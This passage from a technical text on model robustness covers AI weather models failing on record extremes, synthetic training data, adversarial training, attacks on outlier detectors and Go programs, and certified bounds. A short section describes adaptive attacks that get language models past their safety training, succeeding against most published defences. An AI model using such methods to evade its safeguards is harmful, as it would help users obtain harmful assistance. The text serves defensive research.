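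Some forecasts began a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa. The networks trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day, but then the predicted storms almost stopped intensifying. The real storms all fell below 970 hPa, while the typical forecast barely got below 980, so the networks always underestimated peak strength, by around 10 hPa or more. Other forecasts began a day after the storm crossed 988 hPa, so the input itself was outside the training range. The same networks predicted that these storms would weaken.

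For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from networks trained on all the data, or on the random control set, reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and none reached 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster using those networks would have seen a moderate storm and no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

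FourCastNet's forecasts pulled storms back towards the pressures in its training data. This looks more like reversion than the straight-line extrapolation that a record-low pressure might be expected to cause (see *Why networks go wrong on unusual inputs*). FourCastNet is a kind of transformer, so the proofs about ReLU networks don't apply to it.

The problem did not show up in ordinary scores. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weak cyclones, and the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the others. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which aren't rare.

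### Learning from similar storms elsewhere

The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, all outside the tropics, but these didn't help the network predict the missing cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water and have their strongest winds near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, and can combine low pressure with light winds. So although the network had trained on storms with pressures of 960 hPa, none of them were tropical cyclones.

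Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. But the transfer was only partial. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the forecasts of the fully trained networks for only 3 of the 13 Pacific storms tested. This may be because about half of the deleted samples were due to Western Pacific cyclones, which left far fewer strong storms to learn from.

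A developer who lacks local examples of extreme events should therefore look for real ones from elsewhere before making synthetic ones. The events from elsewhere need to develop like the missing ones, and matching them on a single measure isn't enough.

### Record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues tested only one network and one kind of extreme. They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they call this speculation. Wider evidence comes from *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies. It compares networks with physical models, which calculate the weather from equations of motion and so aren't limited to the range of past data.

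The review's most comprehensive test on record-breaking weather, by Zhang and others (2026), covers three well-known networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all forecasts, the networks were mostly more accurate than the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But for heat, cold and wind that broke records from the training period, the physical model was more accurate at nearly every forecast length. The networks underestimated both how many records would occur and how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger the further an event exceeded the old record.

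That test included 162,751 heat records over land for 2020 alone. Each is a record at one grid point, so a single heat wave can produce many of them, and the number of independent events is much smaller.

Studies of individual events have had more mixed results. For the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as the ECMWF model at individual locations, but worse when errors were combined over the region and period. For a 2023 heat wave in northern China, a generative network gave better probabilities than ECMWF's set of physical forecasts, although both underestimated the heat in the northeast. GraphCast and another network forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Sun and others (2026) attribute that success to similar rainstorms elsewhere in the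 data, an explanation that fits the results for cyclones.

Messori and colleagues note that almost all tests on records used networks trained to minimise squared error, which tends to smooth out peaks. Generative networks may do better, but many of the promising results come from their own developers.

Combining a network with a physical model has worked well in many studies. For the North China floods of July 2023, one group fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a regional physical model, which then gave useful forecasts of 400-millimetre rainfall 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when it used a global physical model's forecasts. A developer who has a physical model should try combining it with a network, because this may achieve the required accuracy without synthetic data.

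### Simulating the missing events

Developers often handle rare training examples by repeating them or giving them more weight in the loss. Both methods require the training set to contain some of these examples. If it has none, the developer has to get them from somewhere else.

A physical model can generate strong cyclones that obey the physical laws built into it. Sun and colleagues consider this more promising than using generative AI. But a global forecasting model needs a whole atmosphere as input, and nobody has established how to insert an artificial cyclone without making the surrounding weather unrealistic. Another option is to train on simulations of a warmer climate, where record heat is more common. Messori and colleagues list this among several largely untested approaches.

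Simulation is also slow. To study heat waves that occur once in 1,000 years, a researcher would need to simulate at least 10,000 years, and nearly all of that computation would produce ordinary summers.

#### Rare-event sampling

Rare-event sampling concentrates the computation on simulations that are heading for an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use an AI forecaster to choose them:

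1. Start 400 runs of a physical climate model in early July.
2. At scheduled times, use the AI forecaster to predict how hot the target region will be in the first week of August if each run continues.
3. Copy the most promising runs and stop the least promising ones.
4. Continue the remaining runs with the physical model, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until August.
5. Correct for the copying when calculating probabilities, so that favouring hot runs doesn't make heat waves look more common than they are.

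They tested this on PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times as a check. With 400 runs, the method correctly estimated the severity of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years over France and the US Midwest. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method reduced computation more than a hundredfold on most measures, but much less on one measure for France.

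The AI forecaster was trained on only 100 years of PlaSim data. When it simulated 50,000 summers by itself, it misjudged even heat waves expected once a decade. It was still good enough to rank the runs, which the physical model simulated. A network that predicts extremes poorly can therefore help produce better training data for itself or another network.

Lancelin and colleagues propose training AI models on the resulting heat waves, but they didn't test this or check how closely PlaSim's rarest heat waves match those of the real climate. A network trained on the simulated heat waves would also learn any errors in PlaSim.

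### Imposing the statistics of extremes

A developer may know roughly how often extremes of each size should occur without having examples of them. Extreme Event Aware Learning, or η-learning, adds this knowledge to the loss. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, start with one number that measures how extreme an output is, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a predicted map. The loss is

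average loss on labelled examples + λ · W₁

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures the gap between the distribution of that number in the network's outputs and a reference distribution. For a single number, it is the average gap between matching quantiles:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_network(q) − Q_reference(q)| dq

Here Q(0.99), for example, is the value that 99% of outputs stay below. In practice Chang and Sapsis compare only the top few per cent of the distribution, because the labelled examples already cover ordinary events. Training has these steps:

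1. Choose a reference distribution, using theory, unlabelled data or an explicit assumption.
2. Train the network on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
3. Run it on a large set of unlabelled inputs and rank the outputs by how extreme they are.
4. Select the inputs whose outputs sit at the chosen top quantiles.
5. Train with the combined loss, which fits the labelled examples and moves the selected outputs towards the reference quantiles.
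6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 regularly, since the ranking changes as the network learns.

Suppose the three wettest maps the network predicts have peaks of 100, 110 and 120 millimetres, while the reference distribution has 120, 150 and 200 at the same ranks. The gaps are 20, 40 and 80, and the penalty is their average, about 47. Training then raises the peaks on those three maps.

The reference distribution doesn't show which maps should have the highest peaks. That depends on the network's own ranking, so if the network ranks the wrong day highest, training puts the record rainfall on that day. Ordinary training comes first because starting with a random ranking would make this problem much worse.

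#### The test on rainfall

Chang and Sapsis trained networks to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. The networks had half a year of paired maps and 25 years of coarse maps. The reference was the true distribution of daily peak rainfall over all 25 years, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

The ordinary network missed the heaviest rainfall almost completely, while the η-trained network closely matched the true distribution of peaks. However, the η-trained network sometimes put the heavy rain in the wrong place, and in one example it predicted an extreme on a day that had none. Its root mean square error was 8% higher than the ordinary network's overall, and 9% to 10% higher on the days with the highest real peaks.

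This error measure penalises a sharp forecast twice if it places a downpour 50 kilometres from where it fell, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain it wrongly predicted. A blurred map that shows no downpour can score better despite being less useful. Even so, these results show that the method can get the frequency of extremes right, not that it predicts particular extremes correctly, so it is better suited to planning flood defences than to forecasting individual floods.

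In a simpler test, Chang and Sapsis trained 20 networks on an artificial function with two inputs and one hidden peak. The statistics did little to determine where the networks put the peak. Its location varied with a standard deviation of 4.0, larger than the true peak's distance of 2.9 from the centre.

The method also reproduces any mistake in the reference distribution. In the rainfall task, moving from the lightest to the heaviest assumed tail raised the overall error by 21%. A developer who has to guess the distribution should therefore train with several plausible ones and compare the results.

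### StormGen and Hurricane Harvey

Generative models learn from real events and produce new ones. StormGen, described by Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, generates hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas. It normally takes the first six hours of a storm and a short description, such as how long the storm should last and how hard it should rain. A diffusion model then generates all the remaining hours together, which avoids the errors that can build up when each hour depends on the last.

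The question for synthetic extremes is whether such a model can go beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this for physically realistic weather extremes. To test StormGen, Tsao and colleagues removed from its training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the trained model the beginning of each removed storm and asked for an extreme one, without supplying the storm's actual duration or peak. The model generated 32 versions of each storm.

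For a typical hidden storm, 34% of StormGen's versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. If a storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 100 millimetres per hour, a version would have to last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 80 to 125 millimetres per hour. The share didn't fall steadily as the storms became more severe. This is good evidence that StormGen can produce storms beyond the range it was trained on, although the 34% would be easier to judge if a simpler method had been scored on the same hidden storms.

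For Harvey, the model started from a single hour of rainfall. Over two catchments in Houston, the median of its 64 versions was 268 millimetres in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. The real total was within the generated range, but the median was 60% too high. Tsao and colleagues report that the model's storms generally tend to be too long and too wet, and they warn that the frequencies need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

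StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet because its request specified an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict the storm's intensity from the weather. StormGen's success therefore doesn't show that a forecasting network could recognise the start of a record storm.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker than they look. The comparison of how well added storms fill gaps in a flood catalogue uses altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output. The comparison with a short-range rainfall forecaster uses constructed examples.

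### From realistic examples to better forecasts

Generated extremes can look right without being useful for training. They are useful only if training a second network on them improves its performance on real extremes. StormGen's evaluation didn't include this test, and Lancelin and colleagues left it for later work.

Measures of appearance can be especially uninformative. Yakout, Maiti and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data*, generated small wind maps of tropical cyclones to supplement a class with only 202 of the 140,514 examples. They report an average log-spectral distance of 4.5 decibels between generated and real maps, a measure that compares how much the wind varies at each spatial scale. On the usual definition, this means that power typically differs by almost a factor of three, and even a perfect score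 wouldn't show that the winds fit the storm's pressure. The labels are also a problem because the paper describes the rare class both as equivalent to Category 4 and as early-stage storms with average winds of 50 knots. A network trained on these maps could learn to associate the wrong winds with the most dangerous storms.

There is indirect evidence that suitable examples would help. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, networks whose training data included strong cyclones forecast new ones much better than networks trained without them, and the random control showed that the amount of data wasn't the reason. Perfect synthetic cyclones might bring a similar improvement. The street scenes with painted objects described earlier improved a second network's detection of real objects, but that network only had to flag something unusual, not predict its size or strength.

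A direct test needs at least four networks of the same design:

| Network | Training data | Invented error on real extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Real data without extremes | 16 hPa |
| Control | The same, plus synthetic ordinary storms | 15 hPa |
| Synthetic | The same, plus equally many synthetic extremes | 10 hPa |
| Full data | All real data, including extremes | 6 hPa |

In this example, real extremes reduce the error by 10 hPa and synthetic ones by 6 hPa, so the synthetic storms provide 60% of the benefit of real ones. The control shows that 1 of those 6 hPa could come from having more data. The test storms should come from a later period than all the training data.

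### Checks on synthetic extremes

Some cheaper checks can reject bad examples before anyone trains on them. One is whether the variables fit together physically. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g gravity and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, so the left side measures how steeply pressure changes with distance.

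For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the storm's centre at a latitude of 20°, the right side is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, so Z should rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If a generated storm has the same wind but only half that slope, its pressure field fits a wind of just 35 metres per second. Training on it would teach the network a false relation between pressure and wind.

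An example can pass this check and still not be useful. Breaking the balance also doesn't explain every bad forecast. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke the balance whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones, but only the networks trained without them failed badly on Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of these failures, and that forcing a network to satisfy the balance might not fix its forecasts.

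Distance from the training events matters too. A generated storm that nearly copies a real one adds little, and one that resembles no real storm may be impossible. Real storms kept out of training provide a reasonable standard for this distance. Tsao and colleagues found that StormGen's storms were about as far from their nearest training example as these held-out storms were, and that both groups resembled a separate set of real storms about equally. Many storms made by an older method, which moves recorded storms to new locations, were near-copies.

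The strongest check is to hide real extremes from the generator and see whether it produces similar ones, as in the Harvey test. The developer must keep those extremes out of the training data for every network involved, including the pretraining data of any network the developer only fine-tunes. This is difficult to ensure for a simulator like the one behind Waymo's floods, because it was trained on so many videos. If there are too few real extremes to hide any, Sun and colleagues suggest using several hundred years of output from a physical climate model as the ground truth. The developer trains the generator on a short stretch of that output and compares the extremes it generates with those in the rest.

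Finally, the second network needs testing on storms that didn't become extreme. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tropical storms reach Category 5. A network that predicts Category 5 every time would score perfectly on those 20 but raise false alarms for the other 980. Training on too many synthetic extremes, or on ones that are too strong, makes a network more likely to raise false alarms, yet its score would improve on a test limited to record storms.

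## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each input that most increases the current network's loss, then trains the network on the altered input with the original label. The extra examples are therefore found during training, whereas a developer who makes synthetic storms decides in advance what they should look like.

In the notation used earlier, with θ for the weights and ε for the perturbation budget, the objective is

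min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. For a deep network, nobody can solve either exactly, so each update approximates both:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to find a harmful change within the budget.
3. Compute the weight gradient of the loss on the altered images, treating the changes as fixed.
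4. Take one step with the weights, then discard the altered images, because the new network has different weaknesses.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 1 and 4, and a positive gap favours the correct class. For the input (1, 0.05), the gap is 1.2 and confidence is 77%. With a budget of 0.1, the worst change lowers both numbers by 0.1, to 0.9 and −0.05, which reduces the gap to 0.7 and confidence to 67%. One update at a learning rate of 1 then gives:

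| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| After training on the original input | 1.23 | 4.01 |
| After training on the altered input | 1.30 | 3.98 |

Ordinary training increases both weights. Adversarial training reduces the second, because x₂ is smaller than the budget and the attack can reverse its sign. Over many updates, the network relies less on features that the attack can reverse. Some of those features help on unaltered photos, so accuracy on those photos usually falls (see *Weighing the costs and judging the evidence*).

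### Budget, steps and extra data

The budget should be small enough that the original label is still correct after any allowed change. Large budgets also make the task much harder. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. The training budget seems to have matched the test budget each time, so the drop isn't just due to testing beyond the training budget.

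A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of 2/255 each. Every step needs another pass through the network and back, and the steps can't run in parallel. Golgooni and colleagues compared shorter searches, testing each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten random starts:

| Attack steps in training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
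| 1, with a reduced step size | 84.3% | 45.1% | 56.9% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 26.8% |

The second step brought most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where training takes far more compute, *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten.

Adversarial training also benefits from more images than ordinary datasets contain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. Stopping early limits this drop, and extra data can raise the peak. An old copy of the RobustBench list includes two networks of the same design from October 2020. The one trained with extra data had 65.9% robust accuracy and 91.1% ordinary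 accuracy, compared with 57.1% and 85.3% for the other.

Developers now often generate the extra images with diffusion models. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) took this approach, and *Auto-ART* lists its CIFAR-10 network at 70.7%. But generated images can have wrong labels. If the generator draws a "coat" that looks like a dress, adversarial training trains the network to classify that image, and every perturbed version of it within the budget, as a coat.

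### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is the cheapest version, but it is prone to the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, a sudden collapse in accuracy under stronger attacks.

One explanation, which Golgooni and colleagues credit to Kim and others (2020), is that the one-step attack usually moves every pixel by the full budget, so the network can learn the right answer at that distance without learning it at smaller ones. With a budget of 8, for example, it might classify a coat correctly when the pixels move by 0 or 8 but not when they move by 5. An attack with many small steps would find the failure at 5.

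Golgooni and colleagues offer another explanation, which addresses why the collapse is so abrupt. The attack uses only the sign of each entry in the input gradient. If an entry goes from +0.0001 to −0.0001 after an update, the attack's change to that pixel switches from +8 to −8, although the gradient has hardly moved. Training treats the attack's changes as fixed, an assumption that fails when many of them switch at once. Robust networks tend to have many gradient entries close to zero, which could explain why the collapse comes late in training.

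In a test of this, leaving the 35% of pixel values with the smallest gradients unchanged eliminated the large switches between epochs and kept training from collapsing. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.6%, compared with 45.1% from reducing the step size, but ordinary accuracy was almost 3 points lower.

A fix that works at one perturbation budget can fail at a larger one. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the one-step method N-FGSM nearly matched ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at budgets up to 16/255. At 32/255, its robust accuracy was 0.0%, against 4.1% for ten-step training. A developer who uses one-step training should therefore run a multi-step attack regularly during training and keep the last version of the network that passes. Testing only once an epoch may miss short collapses from which the network later recovers.

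### The best robust accuracy so far

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, published by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at ICLR in 2018, introduced the modern form of adversarial training. RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 network at 87.1% ordinary accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 94.8% and 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network. That robust accuracy is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured two years before AutoAttack existed, so the original claim has held up far better than those of most defences from the same period.

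*VanillaBench*, which examined the RobustBench lists in July 2026, gives these as the most robust networks under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |

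The newest entries on the lists date from 2024, so better networks may exist. All four records also use MeanSparse, a modification made after training, so adversarial training doesn't account for all of their results. It probably accounts for most of the result on CIFAR-10, because a network of the same design and size scored 73.7% in Lee and Chung's comparison of teachers.

Within the perturbation budget, AutoAttack makes even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify about one in five of the photos it normally gets right. The ImageNet figure is similar, but at half the budget.

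### Perturbations and shifts outside the training budget

Training against one kind of change doesn't automatically cover another, because each limit can allow changes that the other rules out. Raising a single colour value by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.5, which the last row of the table allows, but it is 16 times the per-value limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo by 8/255 meets the per-value limit but gives a straight-line distance of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5.

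Unfamiliar kinds of perturbation can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In the MultiRobustBench result described earlier, worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Some of the attacks may also have been stronger than any the models trained for, so the size of the perturbations may explain part of the result.

Common corruptions such as fog, blur and poor lighting also tend to exceed the budget. Brightening a photo by 20% moves a grey pixel from 150 to 180, almost four times the 8 levels that the CIFAR-10 budget allows. Whether adversarial training helps with these larger changes depends on the corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that it improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. Their explanation is that adversarial training makes the network rely less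 on fine detail, which noise and blur disturb, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

Natural shifts, such as photos from a new source, involve no deliberate change to an image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Results were generally poor, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. A retailer worried about customers' phone photos would therefore probably gain more from collecting such photos than from adversarial training.

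### Outlier detectors under attack

An attack on an outlier detector can alter a teapot until the detector accepts it as a garment, or alter a coat until the detector rejects it. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors against both, using PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, averaged over eight collections of outliers:

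| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, confidence | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best without an attack performed worst under attack. Adversarial training of the classifier alone helped only a little, because the network had never trained on outliers. ALOE trains on altered outliers as well as altered ordinary images, and teaches the network to assign equal probability to every class when it sees an outlier. It still did worse than chance when the attack altered both outliers and ordinary images.

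Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, ATD, trains a separate detector on the features of an adversarially trained classifier. The detector learns to distinguish the features of CIFAR-10 images from those of food photos and from synthetic features produced by a second network trained to fool it. During training, PGD alters the CIFAR-10 images and the food photos but not the synthetic features. The robust classifier is essential, since replacing it with an ordinarily trained one reduced AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both the CIFAR-10 images and the outliers were attacked.

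They also found that earlier tests had used the wrong target. The designers of the OSAD defence had attacked its classifier instead of its outlier score. In the new tests, attacking the classifier left OSAD with an AUROC of 0.813, while attacking the outlier score reduced it to 0.544.

The same question applies to SaGD, a more recent method from Li, Chang and Chen's *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025). SaGD combines adversarial training with a search for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and it needs no outlier photos. Averaged over tests with no attack and with five attacks on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 27.7%, compared with 42.6% for ATD, and its AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.874.

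Li and colleagues don't state that their attacks targeted the outlier score, and they list standard attacks for fooling classifiers. In their tests, ATD's AUROC under PGD was 0.796, well above the 0.693 its designers reported. The test outliers differed, but a weaker attack could also explain the gap. SaGD's score depends on the distance between an image and its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a convincing test would attack that distance directly.

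### Three defences for Go programs

Go programs can be used to test adversarial training on a family of failures that people can describe in a sentence. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023, Wang and others trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games, although amateurs can easily beat that adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. People who know of this "cyclic attack" can avoid it without much trouble.

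In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For each one, they trained new adversaries that could query the defended network but not access its weights.

The first defence was already in use. KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's self-play training games from hand-written cyclic positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

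For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, which involved no adversarial training, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process small areas of the board.

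KataGo examines possible future positions before it moves, and it needs about 64 of these "visits" to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New adversary | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
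| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training the network it beat, and the separately trained adversary in the fifth row took less than 5%.

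After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries in most games if it searched enough, and the separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo used 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program at the same number of visits. But more search didn't make KataGo safe, since the final-round adversary still won 42% of games against a far deeper search.

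Most of the successful attacks used variations on the same ring, changing its size, its location and the stones inside it. These details matter little to a human defender. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had seen, but this didn't carry over smoothly to the others. The transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots, but they didn't test this.

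Training on thousands of examples from a family of failures may therefore not protect a network against the whole family, even if the family is simple to describe. A car trained on simulated floods could have the same problem if it learned the particular colours and reflections in the simulations instead of the signs of deep water. To check, the developer should reserve whole variants for testing, such as muddy water or floods at night, and run a new search for failures in the finished network. In Go, success against the adversaries used in training poorly predicted success against new ones.

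Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. The obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds. They suggest developing faster attacks, training against a more varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

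### Language models

Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting every word can preserve it. Developers therefore define the set of inputs by what the user requests, such as help with a crime, and train the model to refuse however the request is worded. Some methods search during training for wordings that elicit harmful responses. Latent adversarial training instead alters the network's internal activations, which lets the search take small steps as it does with images.

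Adversarial training has made language models harder to misuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, also introduced an adversarial training method that greatly improved one model's resistance to a wide range of attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defences for language models, including some that trained the model on examples of attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. New attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in wordings it hasn't seen. Developers should also check that the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would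 pass any test of refusals.

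## Proving bounds on a network's behaviour

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a proof that there is nothing to find, at least close to one particular input. It applies to a stated input, a stated perturbation budget and one exact set of weights, and it usually takes one of two forms:

- Stability: for every change δ within the budget, the correct class has the highest logit at x + δ.
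- Limited confidence: for every change δ within the budget, no class has a probability above a stated limit at u + δ, where u is an outlier.

For the clothing classifier, a stability certificate suits a photo of a coat, and a confidence limit suits one of a glove. Gradient masking can't produce a false certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on an attack. But any further training changes the weights, so the developer must recompute every certificate.

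### Proofs and attacks together

Suppose a developer tests the clothing classifier on 1,000 photos. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, certifies the correct answer for 350 of them. An attack finds no failure for 500 photos, including those 350. Certified accuracy is then 35% and robust accuracy under the attack is 50%, so true robust accuracy is between the two.

The 150 photos in between are undecided. Some may have failures that the attack missed, and others may be safe even though the verifier couldn't prove it. A stronger attack can lower the upper figure, and a better verifier can raise the lower one. Closing the gap completely is often impractical because, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard. The time that known exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

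### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces the value of each input and unit with a range. To find the top of a unit's range, IBP uses the top of an input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. It does the reverse to find the bottom of the unit's range, then applies ReLU to both ends.

Take an input of (0.6, 0.2) and a budget of 0.1 for each number, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3:

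| Quantity | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ − h₁ | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The bounds in the last row are too loose because IBP treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. h₂ reaches its minimum only when x₁ = 0.5, while h₁ reaches its maximum only when x₁ = 0.7. x₁ cancels out of h₂ − h₁, which always equals 2x₂.

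Suppose the correct class leads the other class by h₂ − h₁ − 0.1. This lead is never below 0.1, so no change to the input within the budget changes the predicted class. But IBP's lower bound on the lead is only −0.1, so the verifier has to report the input as unproved.

These errors accumulate from layer to layer. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure them by tightness, which is the width of the narrowest correct range divided by the width of IBP's range. In the example, tightness is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The researchers prove that tightness averages about 0.056 in a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, and that it shrinks exponentially with depth.

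### Training on the bounds

Certified training makes it easier to prove bounds on a network's behaviour. At each step, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes each training image and computes a range for the correct class's logit lead over every other class. The loss is the cross-entropy when every lead takes the lowest value in its range. No perturbation within the budget can produce a higher loss, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

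Training on the bounds also makes them tighter. The two-unit network above computes 2x₂ by adding x₁ in one place and subtracting it in another. A single unit, ReLU(2x₂), gives the same output on these inputs, and IBP gives its exact range, 0.2 to 0.6. Ordinary training does not favour either version, but training on the bounds favours the single unit because its worst-case loss is lower.

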